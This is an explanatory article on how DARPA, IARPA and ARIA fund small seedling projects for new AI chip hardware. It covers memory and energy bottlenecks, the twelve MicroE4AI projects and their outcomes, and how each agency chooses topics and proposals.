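# Government seedling funding for next-generation AI chips and its effect on AI progress

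## What is a research seedling, and why would AI need new hardware?

A research seedling is a small, short, publicly funded project that tests whether a risky idea deserves a full research programme. Two American agencies use the word. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has paid for speculative military research since 1958, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), founded in 2006, does the same for US intelligence agencies. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also pays for early, risky work. All three have funded new kinds of computing hardware for artificial intelligence, hoping for machines that do more calculation per unit of energy or money than the chips now on sale.

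### What the agencies mean by a seedling

A seedling typically lasts nine to twelve months and costs less than $1 million, according to IARPA's *Seedlings*, a web page that the agency last updated in May 2026. Its purpose is to take an idea "from disbelief to doubt". Most specialists expect the idea to fail, and the project succeeds if it leaves them unsure. Federal Times' *IARPA funding brings ideas from disbelief to doubt* (2016) quotes a longer version of the definition, which adds that the seedling helps IARPA decide whether to pay for a full programme of three to five years.

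DARPA's seedlings are similar and often shorter. In a guide for applicants from March 2017, DARPA described projects of three to nine months that answer one specific question with very few staff. In *Seeds of Technological Change*, a talk she gave as head of the agency's Defense Sciences Office, Tompkins (2015) said that a seedling moves a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt", and a programme moves a technology from "possibility" to "capability". DARPA's *Seedling Week* (2024) offered biologists up to six awards of at most $500,000 each, and winners who presented in the morning could sign an agreement the same afternoon. DARPA's *DSO Pitch Day Solicitation* (2025) sought short efforts "with the potential to grow into groundbreaking new DARPA programs", and DARPA's *DSO Pitch Day Solicitation Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) limited them to nine months and $400,000.

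Much of what the agency pays for is information, mainly for the programme manager, the official who proposes research topics and has a large say in which projects get money, usually on a fixed term. DARPA's *MXO Office-wide Innovative Solutions Opening* (2026), a standing call for ideas about materials, components and computing, gives priority to short studies and proof-of-concept experiments that inform new programme ideas. It describes an ideal study as one that helps a programme manager answer questions such as "What are the risks?" and "What difference will it make?" A seedling that shows an idea to be hopeless can therefore be worth funding, since it may save the agency from spending much more on that idea over several years.

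A seedling also differs from a university grant, although universities often win seedlings. A grant typically lets researchers pursue their own line of enquiry fairly freely. Catherine Cotell, then IARPA's deputy director of research, told Federal News Network in 2020 that, unlike the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health, her agency typically buys research under procurement contracts. A contract specifies what the performer (the organisation that does the work) must deliver. The distinction isn't always clear, because DARPA's Defense Sciences Office also offers cooperative agreements, which are more like grants.

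A seedling differs even more from a factory subsidy, which helps a manufacturer build or equip a plant for a process that already works, or nearly does. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026) rules out both manufacturing scale-up and research that mainly yields "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of practice". (A BAA, or broad agency announcement, is a government call that states a research problem and invites different approaches to it.) *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) puts the cost of a leading-edge chip factory at $15–20 billion, so a $1 million seedling would pay for at most one fifteen-thousandth of it.

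### What an AI chip does

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. To produce an output, the chip turns the input into numbers, multiplies them by tables of weights (matrices), adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer of the model, which repeats the process with different weights. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic. The weights usually don't fit on the processor, so they are stored in separate memory chips and moved to the arithmetic units whenever a calculation needs them. In data centres, that memory is mostly high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor.

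Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, from data. It takes weeks on large clusters of chips and processes many pieces of text at once. Inference runs the finished model, and users want its answers within seconds. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) divides inference into two phases. The chip first reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, much as training does. It then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, fetching the weights again for each token.

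A standard formula, the roofline model, shows why this second phase is awkward. The speed a chip can reach is the smaller of two quantities:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. When the chip serves one user, it uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, so I is about one operation per byte. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists Nvidia's Rubin R100 with eight stacks of the newest memory at 2,048 gigabytes per second each, or about 16 terabytes per second in total. Reading 140 gigabytes at that rate takes about 8.5 milliseconds, which limits the chip to roughly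 120 tokens per second. Faster arithmetic units would not raise that limit.

Operators partly avoid the problem by serving many users together, so that the chip can use each weight it fetches for several users. But each user's conversation has its own store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, which the chip must also reread for each token. Patel and Singh calculate that in long conversations the cache can be about as large as the weights.

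Edge computing means running a model far from any data centre, on or near the sensor, phone or vehicle that uses it, where power is scarce and high-bandwidth memory is impractical. Designers of such devices care a great deal about TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt. One TOPS/W equals one operation per picojoule (a trillionth of a joule).

Performance per watt is easy to overstate. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) warns that it varies with the length of the input, the precision of the numbers and the number of requests the chip handles together, and recommends reporting the power of the full platform. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the energy of one multiply-and-add at 0.1–5 picojoules in the logic circuits alone, but at 10–100 picojoules across a whole GPU- or TPU-class system.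 The low ends of those ranges correspond to 10 TOPS/W for the circuits and 0.1 TOPS/W for the whole system.

Buyers of data-centre chips tend to look at price-performance, the computation they get per unit of money spent on hardware, rather than energy efficiency. A device can be energy-efficient but have poor price-performance, or the reverse.

### Why ordinary progress may fall short

For decades chips improved without anyone having to rethink them, because transistors kept shrinking. IARPA doubted that this would continue. Its call for AI-chip seedlings, *Next-Generation Microelectronics in Support of Artificial Intelligence (MicroE4AI) Seedling Research Topics* (2021), named physical limits on transistors, electrical wiring and memory as the reason.

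The oldest difficulty is the end of Dennard scaling. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues observed that smaller transistors don't have to make a chip hotter. The energy to switch a transistor is proportional to CV², where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and V is the operating voltage. If every dimension shrinks to 70% of its previous size, C and V can fall by the same proportion, which cuts the switching energy to about 34%. The transistor can also switch about 1.4 times as often, so its power falls to 49%. Its area also falls to 49%, so the power per square centimetre stays the same. Each generation therefore brought more transistors and higher clock speeds with no extra heat.

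This stopped around 2005 or 2006. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains that a transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch and leaks some current even when off, and that neither this voltage nor the leakage shrinks in proportion to the transistor's size. If the voltage stays the same while the area halves, the chip runs hotter. Clock speeds stalled near 4 GHz, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), and manufacturers turned to putting several processors on one chip.

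The effect is still visible in designs for transistors that have yet to reach the market. *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies* (2026) simulated an AI accelerator in two future transistor generations and found that, at equal voltage, the denser one raised power density from 70 to 162 watts per square centimetre. When the denser chip ran only as fast as its predecessor, it needed 0.56 volts instead of 1.0, and its power density was 55 watts per square centimetre instead of 148. Designers can still make a chip denser and cooler if they give up the extra speed that denser transistors used to provide without raising power density.

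The rising price of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, is a separate constraint. In October 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* put the price of a 3-nanometre wafer from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC at around $20,000. Estimates for the 2-nanometre generation ranged from 10–20% more to over 50% more. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* relayed a figure at the high end, above $30,000 and about twice the price of a 5-nanometre wafer. These are trade-press reports of private prices, and they vary so widely that only the upward direction is safe to rely on.

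A more expensive wafer isn't a problem if it holds proportionally more transistors, and for most of the industry's history it held far more. TechSpot reports a view that the cost per transistor has roughly stagnated since the 28-nanometre generation, whose wafers cost about $3,000 in 2014. For memory, Ma and Patterson found that the cost per gigabyte of the high-bandwidth type rose by a factor of 1.35 between 2023 and 2025. The evidence on ordinary memory conflicts. *The Future of Memory* (2025) describes its cost per byte as flat for over a decade, while Ma and Patterson show it nearly halving between 2022 and 2025, before a surge in 2026.

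The difficulty that affects AI most directly is the energy needed to move data. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) gives 1.31 picojoules for a 32-bit arithmetic operation on a 7-nanometre chip and 250–450 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory. (Lee works for SK Hynix, which makes such memory.) *RPU* (2026) cites a more recent and slightly lower figure of 3.44 picojoules per bit for the HBM3e generation, or 220 picojoules for 64 bits.

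For the 70-billion-weight model, fetching all the weights once would then take about 3.9 joules, while the arithmetic for one token would take under 0.2 joules, even if every operation used as much energy as a 32-bit one. If twenty users shared each fetch, fetching and arithmetic would use roughly equal energy per token, so the imbalance depends heavily on how an operator runs the machine.

Newer chip factories do little to close the gap between the energy used for arithmetic and the energy used to move data. Drawing on measurements by Google engineers, *Exstill* (2026) reports that between the 45- and 7-nanometre generations, the energy needed for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, while the energy needed to send a signal along a wire fell by less than a factor of two. Reaching external memory over a conventional interface took as much energy as before.

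### How specialised chips have filled the gap

AI hardware has nonetheless become much faster, and much of the gain comes from specialisation. A general-purpose processor uses much of its area and energy to manage instructions rather than do arithmetic. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally a chip for drawing images, has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, which suits matrix multiplication. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) goes further and builds the matrix multiplication into the circuit. Both also save energy and memory traffic by using numbers with fewer bits, since AI models tolerate rounding better than most scientific software. IARPA acknowledged in its 2021 call that recent gains had come from chips of this kind.

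Ma and Patterson note that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, but their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. Those are annual growth rates of about 55% and 33%. Vendors have since moved to roughly annual releases, and Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in around 80% of AI-chip revenue.

Researchers disagree about what should come next. IARPA wanted co-design, in which one team develops materials, circuits, architecture and algorithms together rather than in sequence. Reed, Gannon and Dongarra (2022) reached a similar view about supercomputers in *Reinventing High Performance Computing*. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, agree that memory is the bottleneck, but their remedies stay close to existing manufacturing. They propose stacking flash memory in tall stacks and placing logic chips directly above or below memory chips.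 Patel and Singh judge that photonic chips (which compute with light) and neuromorphic chips (which imitate nerve cells) are not ready for production at the scale of the largest models. The problem the agencies describe is therefore well established, but it is much less clear that the solution has to come from the exotic devices a seedling typically explores.

### From an award to more capable AI

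A seedling speeds up AI only if the award leads to a working device, the device becomes a product, the product makes computation cheaper, and cheaper computation leads to more capable AI. Any of these steps can fail. The agencies choose ideas that most experts expect to fail, so many awards will yield no useful device. A device that works in a laboratory still needs a manufacturer, software and customers, and Ma and Patterson see "a near disconnect between research and practice" in the field. Industry's share of papers at computer architecture conferences fell from about 40% in 1976 to under 4% at the leading conference in 2025. A product lowers the cost of computation only if it beats the commercial chips on sale when it arrives, several chip generations after the seedling began. AI developers would then have to use the savings for larger training runs or longer inference, and get better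 models as a result. Ma and Patterson assume that last step ("Rapidly improving hardware enables AI advances") and don't estimate the size of the effect.

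## What did the United States buy with its seedling money for AI chips?

IARPA's seedling money for AI chips went to MicroE4AI (Microelectronics for Artificial Intelligence), a set of twelve projects that followed an act of Congress that set a $15 million ceiling. There is little public evidence of what the projects achieved. The clearest result is software that ran on a spacecraft near the Moon. The staff of one photonic-chip project have since moved to a company that builds quantum computers.

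### The law and the call

The law dates from 27 December 2020 and is section 3334i of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Congress found that faster, more energy-efficient and more resilient computing was important to national security and to American leadership in AI. It also found that multidisciplinary teams co-designing chips for AI "will lead to unprecedented capabilities". The second finding is a prediction, and the law contains no evidence for it.

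The law directed IARPA to award contracts, grants or other agreements for research on chips. The research could cover new computing models, materials, devices, architectures and algorithms; ways around the physical limits of transistors, wiring and memory; long-term work that joins chemistry and physics to circuit and algorithm design; and anything else that the director thought would promote microelectronics research. Congress capped the total at $15 million but set no minimum, and it didn't ask IARPA to report on the results.

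IARPA issued its call four months later, on 30 April 2021, with a title and several phrases that closely match the law's. Nextgov's *Intel Community Needs Next-Gen Microelectronics for Future of AI* reported that the call had two research areas. The first covered the combination of hardware, software, algorithms and architecture for uses such as autonomous vehicles, biometrics and remote sensing, as well as tools that protect chips against tampering and faulty manufacture. The second covered new materials and fabrication methods, along with approaches from the life and social sciences.

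Applicants could first send a white paper, a short outline of their idea, by 17 May. IARPA strongly encouraged this step but did not require it, and then advised each team whether to write a full proposal. Seventeen days is little time to assemble a team of chemists, circuit designers and programmers, so the timetable probably favoured groups that were already working together. The original deadline for proposals was 30 June, but IARPA's programme page, *MicroE4AI*, lists 7 July, so the agency seems to have added a week. The projects began in September.

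Each team had nine months to produce a proof of concept. The teams IARPA kept on had another 15 months to build a working demonstration. These were large seedlings by IARPA's standards. The first phase resembles an ordinary seedling, while the second looks more like the start of a full programme.

### How far the money went

Fifteen million dollars divided among twelve projects averages at most $1.25 million each. Nextgov reported a cap of $5 million on the two phases together, which must apply to each project, because one project alone came close to it. Twelve projects at $5 million would have cost $60 million, so only a few could have received close to the maximum.

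At least two teams announced the size of their awards. Lightmatter, a Boston company that makes photonic hardware, had a $4.8 million project with Boston University and Harvard. UC Davis expected $2.4 million over two phases if its work went well. Its announcement mentions IARPA but not MicroE4AI, although UC Davis is on the programme's list and its project also started in September. If both teams received the full amount, and all the money counted towards the $15 million cap, the other ten projects shared at most $7.8 million, an average of $780,000 each for two years of work.

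These sums are tiny for the chip industry, even compared with a single start-up's funding. Lightmatter raised $400 million in October 2024, bringing its total to around $850 million, according to *Google backs Lightmatter again in $400M fundraising* (2024). MicroE4AI's entire funding ceiling is less than 2% of that total. Lightmatter had completed a $33 million round in 2019, before the law existed, so IARPA was a minor backer of a firm that already had investors.

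### Who did the work

IARPA counts twelve seedlings on its programme page but lists only eleven lead organisations. The agency's article *MicroE4AI* (2022) also mentions the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which, like Arizona State University, worked on ferroelectric materials. The institute may have led the twelfth project or been Arizona State's partner.

The article gives research subjects for seven of the eleven. Lightmatter and the Colorado company Advanced Space described their own. IARPA did not state a subject for Purdue or the University of Southern California in either place.

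| Lead organisation | Subject |
|---|---|
| Advanced Space | Machine learning for spacecraft navigation |
| Arizona State University | Ferroelectric materials, which keep an electrical state without power |
| Chip Scan | Integrity of devices |
| General Electric | MEMS (microscopic moving parts on a chip) |
| GenXComm | Photonic processing |
| Intel Federal | Integrity of devices |
| Lightmatter | Photonic computing for autonomous vehicles |
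| Purdue University | Not stated |
| SRI | Algorithms and management of training data |
| University of California, Davis | Photonic processing |
| University of Southern California | Not stated |

At most five of the nine known subjects involve a new kind of physical device for computing, and General Electric's may not have been for computing. The other four concern software or security. Security work can make a chip more trustworthy without making it faster. Chip Scan, for instance, sells a tool that searches a chip's design for undocumented features before the chip reaches the market. The firm developed that tool with money from DARPA and other defence offices, so it isn't a product of MicroE4AI. The law and the call allowed all of this, but it means that only part of a small budget went towards better AI hardware in the usual sense.

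Four government laboratories tested the teams' work: the Army Research Laboratory, the Naval Research Laboratory, the Naval Information Warfare Center and Sandia National Laboratories. IARPA's programme page doesn't give the test results, the total spent, the projects that reached the second phase, or any full research programme that grew out of them. It refers readers to Google Scholar for publications. IARPA may well have learned more than it has published, but outsiders can't judge whether the information was worth the money.

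### From national leadership to small devices

The law's stated concern was American leadership in AI and a "worldwide competition for economic and national security". IARPA's parent body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, repeated the leadership aim in its announcement of the call, *IARPA Launches MicroE4AI Seedling BAA* (2021).

The programme that emerged, MicroE4AI, focused more narrowly on edge computing. On its programme page, IARPA acknowledges that GPUs and other general-purpose processors are flexible and suit AI well, but says they are expensive and seldom small, use a lot of energy, and depend on a connection to large stores of data. The agency hoped for smart sensors, navigation systems for drones, better ways to detect tampering, and chips that mix analogue, digital and photonic calculation.

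Some of this narrowing was already in the call, which asked for improvements in size, weight and power. By May 2022 the programme manager, Noel Wheeler, was describing the benefit as one for intelligence work. He told IARPA that agencies would be able to "more quickly sift out high quality information" with less human oversight.

None of this would do much directly for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. Developers train those models in data centres, where chips need high memory bandwidth and good price-performance but don't need to fit inside a drone. A better edge chip might let a satellite run a modest model on board without changing the cost of training a large one.

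A device that saves energy in edge chips might eventually help in data-centre chips too, because both spend much of their energy on matrix multiplication and on moving data. Someone would still have to redevelop it for the larger machine, which has different requirements. In photonic computing, for example, limited precision had made training state-of-the-art models "a far-fetched goal", according to *Mirage* (2023), which proposes a number system to get around the problem. A chip in a car's camera can tolerate more rounding because it only runs a finished model.

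### Software near the Moon

Advanced Space produced the most concrete public result. Its task, according to the company's *Proud Partner of IARPA*, was to detect when a spacecraft's navigation had gone wrong and identify the likely cause.

A navigation system predicts where the spacecraft should be, compares the prediction with measurements from ground stations or other spacecraft, and corrects its estimate. It usually does this with a Kalman filter, which weighs the prediction against the measurements according to how uncertain each is. If the system models the forces on the spacecraft correctly, the differences left after the correction are scattered randomly around zero. A pattern in them suggests an error, such as an unrecorded manoeuvre or a wrong figure for atmospheric drag. Interpreting these patterns normally takes an experienced navigator.

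In a paper on the same problem, *Transformers for Orbit Determination Anomaly Detection and Classification* (Ré, Popplewell and colleagues, 2024), engineers at the company described how a neural network could do the job. They simulated 24-hour stretches of flight in Earth orbit and made the filter fail in known ways. They generated about 20,000 examples for each of five classes: normal flight, and errors in drag, gravity, manoeuvres and the pressure of sunlight. The network then learned to assign each set of leftover differences to a class.

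SigmaZero, the company's software for MicroE4AI, ran on CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft near the Moon that Advanced Space designed and operates. Advanced Space (2024) reported two tests. On 29 January 2024, SigmaZero classified one simulated case, a small manoeuvre that the filter had not accounted for. On 10 March it classified nine more, one for each of eight kinds of fault and one for normal flight. Every output matched the answer the team expected.

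This shows that the software works correctly on a spacecraft's computer. But it gives little evidence of how often the network would recognise a real fault, because there were only ten inputs, all simulations of spacecraft in Earth orbit.

IARPA's director, Catherine Marsh, called the tests "a significant milestone" for MicroE4AI, but they did not involve a new chip. Advanced Space uploaded the software after CAPSTONE went into space in June 2022, so it ran on the computer already on board. The tests arguably still count as a success for the programme, because efficient AI chips can help with navigation only once someone has turned it into a problem that a neural network can solve. Ré and colleagues make roughly this argument. They say that ordinary processors already run such networks efficiently, and they expect future chips to do so with far better performance per watt.

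The tests also came after September 2023, when the two-year programme was due to end, and Marsh spoke of the teams as still at work, so some projects evidently ran late or IARPA extended them. In November 2024 Advanced Space announced a small-business contract from the US Space Force to study AI that helps satellites protect themselves without instructions from the ground. The company said it would draw on its earlier work for IARPA, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The contract covers a feasibility study, so it continues the research but does not put SigmaZero into regular use.

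### Where the photonics went

Three of the listed teams worked on photonics, and their paths diverged.

GenXComm, a Texas telecommunications company later known as GXC, had developed a "photonic tensor core", a chip that does matrix arithmetic with light. *Photonic Tensore Cores for Edge Compute* describes a machine-learning accelerator that students at UT Austin built around one of the company's photonic chips. Their prototype worked, though they left gains of "several orders of magnitude" to future versions. The students don't mention IARPA, so their accelerator may have been unrelated to the seedling.

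In January 2024 GXC sold its photonics business to ORCA Computing, a British maker of photonic quantum computers. Quantum Computing Report (2024) noted that the team had won a MicroE4AI award for using the technology in AI. The intellectual property and staff went to ORCA, and a GXC executive became ORCA's chief technology officer (Flaherty, *UK startup Orca Computing buys US photonics group*). The companies did not disclose the price. GXC wanted to concentrate on private mobile networks, and by November 2024 GXC itself had a buyer, the energy and infrastructure group Motive Companies (Blackman, 2024, *US private 5G provider GXC sells to energy and infrastructure outfit*).

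The technology therefore survived, but in another country and for another kind of computer. This may not be a commercial failure, but it is an awkward outcome for a law meant to secure American leadership in AI.

Lightmatter has done far better as a business. Its team proposed a system for IARPA that used light for the large matrix calculations and electronics for storage and the remaining steps. Lightmatter's more recent announcements are mostly about optical links that carry data between chips, known as interconnects, and the lasers that supply their light. It has also joined an Nvidia programme to make its links compatible with Nvidia's hardware. These links may well matter to frontier AI, because large models run on many chips at once. But there is little basis for crediting the seedling with them, since they use light to move data and the IARPA project used it to calculate.

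At UC Davis, Ben Yoo's group set out to stack photonic and electronic circuits in three dimensions. At the start of the grant, the university said the goal was around 100 times the throughput and energy efficiency of the best existing technology, but it did not report measurements.

The group seems to have found more money for the idea. The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Hardware (AI HW) Projects* (2025) includes $5.7 million for a UC Davis project on three-dimensional electronic-photonic circuits, with nearly the same abbreviated name as the IARPA project. It aims for more than 10 TOPS/W and over ten times the "throughput power density" of current systems. The measure differs from the earlier one, but the target sounds more modest. The plan is to bring the technology to readiness level 5 on a nine-point scale, which is roughly a component that works in realistic conditions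 and still some way from a product.

### Larger awards to the same organisations

The Department of Defense list contains nine projects worth $44.6 million, about three times MicroE4AI's ceiling. Four of them, worth $22 million, went to organisations that had led MicroE4AI seedlings. Except for UC Davis, the technical link between the seedlings and the later projects is weak or unknown, so the overlap alone does not show that the research moved into a larger programme.

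Arizona State's $6 million project uses resistive memory, which stores a value as electrical resistance, to build a radiation-resistant chip for satellites. Its seedling was on ferroelectrics, and the Department of Defense traces the newer work to a process from Sandia and a research centre sponsored by the Air Force. Intel Federal's $1.6 million is for a system that learns from images by encoding them as very long strings of bits. Its seedling was on the integrity of devices. Purdue has the largest of the four awards, $8.7 million for doing arithmetic inside magnetic memory. This work might continue Purdue's seedling, but the seedling's subject has not been published.

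The department doesn't mention MicroE4AI in the list. The laboratories are also prominent and would probably win defence contracts anyway. Only the $5.7 million for UC Davis looks like a continuation, and even there IARPA's money may not have been decisive, because Yoo had several other sponsors at the time, including the National Science Foundation and Intel.

### A second law

In the annual defence act of December 2023, Congress told IARPA to "establish or otherwise oversee" a programme of microelectronics research (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 7507*, reproduced in the AI-policy database AGORA). The section repeated much of the 2020 law, including the passage on the physical limits of transistors, wiring and memory, and added a longer list of subjects.

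The new list included optical communication networks, quantum technologies, the use of generative AI in design, and photonic processors, which three MicroE4AI teams had already been studying. The most surprising addition was "safety and controls for generative artificial intelligence applications for the intelligence community", which has little to do with chips in the ordinary sense. The law did not explain what such controls should do or whether they belonged in hardware.

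The 2023 law did not repeat the $15 million cap or name any other sum. The programme was "subject to the availability of appropriations", and IARPA could pay for it from money already authorised for its parent office under the National Intelligence Program. An authorisation permits spending, but a separate appropriation supplies the cash, so the law let IARPA use an existing budget without guaranteeing it new money. The words "or otherwise oversee" might also let the agency meet its obligation with work it was already doing. The law by itself is therefore not evidence that a new programme began.

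The 2023 law required IARPA to regularly brief several congressional committees on the programme's progress and outcomes, which the 2020 law had not done. Congress removed that requirement about two years later, in 2025, according to an editorial note to section 3334s of the U.S. Code, *Programs for next-generation microelectronics in support of artificial intelligence*. The law still requires a programme if there is money for one.

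## Who chooses the topics and the winning proposals?

Congress picked the subject of MicroE4AI, which is unusual. At DARPA, IARPA and ARIA, a topic normally starts with a programme manager (called a programme director at ARIA), who then helps choose the winning proposals. Outside experts may advise on the choice, but their scores don't decide it the way they often do at agencies that fund university science.

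### From idea to award at DARPA

New AI hardware fits most naturally in DARPA's Multi X Office (MXO), which was called the Microsystems Technology Office until 20 May 2026. DARPA (2026) said the new name reflects a move from individual components to whole systems. Pure AI software is generally outside MXO's scope, according to DARPA's *FAQ* on the change. The agency's Information Innovation Office continues to work on AI methods, and on the same day it went back to an older name, the Information Processing Techniques Office.

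DARPA says MXO judges ideas by the same criteria as before. But chip designers now share the office with specialists in polymers, energy storage and robotics, so they may face more competition for its money. They may also benefit, because the office hopes to create new industries in fields including "compute-energy".

MXO published an open call along with its new name, and teams can send in ideas until April 2027. The call has three thrusts, which DARPA plans to change from time to time:

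- materials and components that go beyond CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's chips
- tools, manufacturing processes and supply chains that the United States can run at home
- new ways to sense, compute and communicate, including some that don't rely on electronics alone.

An AI chip that calculates with analogue signals could fit the first or third thrust. Work under any thrust has to lead to "new warfighter capability".

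A team must submit an abstract first, because DARPA reads full proposals only from teams it has invited. Staff first check whether the idea is applicable. It must fit a thrust, matter to the office's current investments, and match the expertise and interests of its programme managers. It must also promise more than an evolutionary improvement, not duplicate other work, and not already have government funding. DARPA can drop an abstract that fails these tests without assessing its technical quality.

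A sound proposal for an analogue chip could therefore fail because nobody in the office works on analogue computing. It might do better a few years later, after new managers arrive, so DARPA partly chooses its topics when it hires people. The agency's FAQ describes MXO's scope as "any idea that a program manager has", as long as the idea is disruptive enough and fits the office's skills.

DARPA judges the remaining abstracts on two criteria. The first is whether the team understands the technical problem and the main risks, and has an innovative, plausible approach. The second is whether the team can reach its goals at a rough cost that is reasonable for the level of risk. DARPA may then invite a written or oral proposal and can tell the team which problems to address and what to deliver, so the project can change considerably before the team writes the full proposal.

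DARPA gives the most weight to scientific and technical merit when it judges full proposals, followed by the contribution to its mission and then the price. It discourages teams from keeping the price down by offering low-risk ideas and junior staff.

### The Heilmeier questions

DARPA hopes a short study will help answer questions from a list of eight by George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. According to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, the agency still uses these questions to assess every proposed programme. The table applies them to an imaginary seedling for an analogue chip, with invented figures.

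| Question | Answer for the imaginary chip |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Let a small drone recognise vehicles on video for a whole flight, without a radio link to a data centre. |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | A digital chip fetches the model's weights from memory again and again, which drains the battery. |
| What is new, and why should it work? | The weights stay in the memory array as electrical resistances, and the currents through them give the products and sums. A small array already works in the laboratory. |
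| Who cares, and what difference would it make? | Drone crews, who could search a larger area or work where an enemy jams the radio. |
| What are the risks? | The resistances drift with temperature, and the circuits that convert between analogue and digital signals may use up the energy saved. |
| How much will it cost? | $400,000. |
| How long will it take? | Nine months. |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | At month four, the array's error stays below 2% from 0 to 60°C. At month nine, the chip matches a digital chip's accuracy to within one percentage point on a fifth of the energy, with the converters included. |

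Nine months is long enough to measure the drift and the converters' energy use, but too short to find out whether the chip would make a drone more useful, which also depends on the motors, the camera and the digital chips on sale by then. The manager would have to answer that question by other means before asking for a full programme.

The last row matters most to later readers of the results because, without the words "with the converters included", the team could pass its final exam by reporting only the array's energy.

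### A faster route

In the open call, researchers propose the ideas. DARPA also used a quicker scheme in which it announced a narrow topic and teams competed to work on it. DARPA's *Microsystems Exploration* (2024), which ran from October 2024 to October 2025, set out the rules. The subjects included photonics, organic circuits, hardware security and quantum computing. Each topic stayed open for at most 60 days. An award could reach $2 million, including any money the team put in, and a project could last up to 24 months. Some topics had only one phase, while others had a feasibility study and an optional proof of concept.

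DARPA described its target both as finalising a contract less than 120 days "from idea inception" and as making awards within 120 days of announcing a topic. The first is harder to meet, since someone at the agency must turn the idea into an announcement before any team can apply. DARPA could enforce only the second, by ending negotiations with a team that had not signed by the 120th day.

To save time, the agency supplied a model agreement and kept the right to reject changes to it. It also paid fixed sums for completed milestones. These terms probably suited small companies better than universities with slow legal departments.

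### What IARPA looks for

IARPA stated preferences but no scoring criteria in its public notice for MicroE4AI. It favoured research that could transform how hardware and software work together, from the properties of materials to the finished software. It welcomed ideas inspired by art or anthropology and excluded subjects that its other programmes already covered.

The nearest published example of its criteria is IARPA's *Biointelligence and Biosecurity for the Intelligence Community (B24IC) Seedling Research Topic* (2022). This call repeats much of the 2021 notice's wording, has the same nine- and fifteen-month phases, and limits each award to just under $4 million. However, it excluded research that only made existing instruments smaller, lighter or less power-hungry, whereas IARPA had requested improvements of that kind under MicroE4AI.

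For the biosecurity seedlings, IARPA made the white paper compulsory. Government experts considered whether each team was technically qualified and whether its approach interested the government. They could also limit invitations to stay within the budget or to cover a range of topics.

IARPA then judged full proposals on two equally weighted factors, technical quality and the availability of funds. Within technical quality, scientific merit counted for more than relevance to the agency's mission. The funding factor covered the budget and "program balance", which could mean backing several different approaches, so a proposal could score lower if IARPA already had enough similar ones.

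IARPA said it would assess each proposal on its own merits instead of against the others, because the teams were not all proposing the same task. The proposals still competed for money, since IARPA could review them in batches and stop when the funds ran out. A strong proposal might go unfunded because the reviewers reached it late.

Outside specialists could advise, but only government staff could recommend or select a project, and the Scientific Review Official made the final decision. Near the end of the first phase, IARPA decided whether to continue funding each project. It judged the work using reports from months four and eight, but it also considered its own budget and priorities, so a seedling could meet all its targets and still end after nine months.

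### How ARIA settled on training hardware

ARIA makes more of its choices in public. A programme director first defines an "opportunity space", a broad field that seems neglected, and then publishes a thesis proposing a programme within it. Suraj Bramhavar called his space Nature Computes Better. In *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (November 2023), Bramhavar argued that natural systems process information efficiently because they typically don't separate memory from calculation, they make use of noise, and they don't work in fixed time steps. He proposed hardware that would do the same for a few kinds of calculation common in AI, especially matrix multiplication.

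He also said he had not worked out which workloads the programme should focus on, whether its performance targets were far enough ahead of where industry would be in three to five years, or how much money each type of award needed.

ARIA invited comments, held workshops and consulted experts. It concluded that the vast majority of AI-hardware research concerned inference, for both technical and economic reasons, even though what AI can do depends on the ability to train models. ARIA therefore considered training hardware important and underserved, and made it the focus of the resulting programme, Scaling Compute. Inference hardware now matters more to what AI can do than it did in 2023, because developers also get better answers by giving a trained model more computation.

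The consultation changed the plan less than this account might suggest. Bramhavar's original thesis already included new training algorithms, and one of its diagrams showed a cheaper training chip as an example goal. The thesis had left the choice of workload open, and the consultation settled it.

A clearer change is that ARIA's *Scaling Compute call for proposals* (2024) has a separate area for software that simulates whole systems. The original thesis had two types of award: "bold solutions" for coordinated teams building integrated systems, and "bold ideas" for proofs of concept. ARIA added the simulation area after the people it consulted persuaded it that too little money went into analysing how a new component would affect a whole computer.

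Applicants for a programme award submit a concept paper and then a full proposal. The programme director reviews the proposals with at least three other experts, two of them from outside the agency, according to ARIA's *Project review and selection process*. The director considers the experts' scores but makes the final recommendations. ARIA's *Applicant guidance* says that the agency expects proposals to "spike", meaning that they may be outstanding on one criterion and weak on another, which an average score would hide. It also says that the agency considers the programme's projects as a whole when it makes the final selection.

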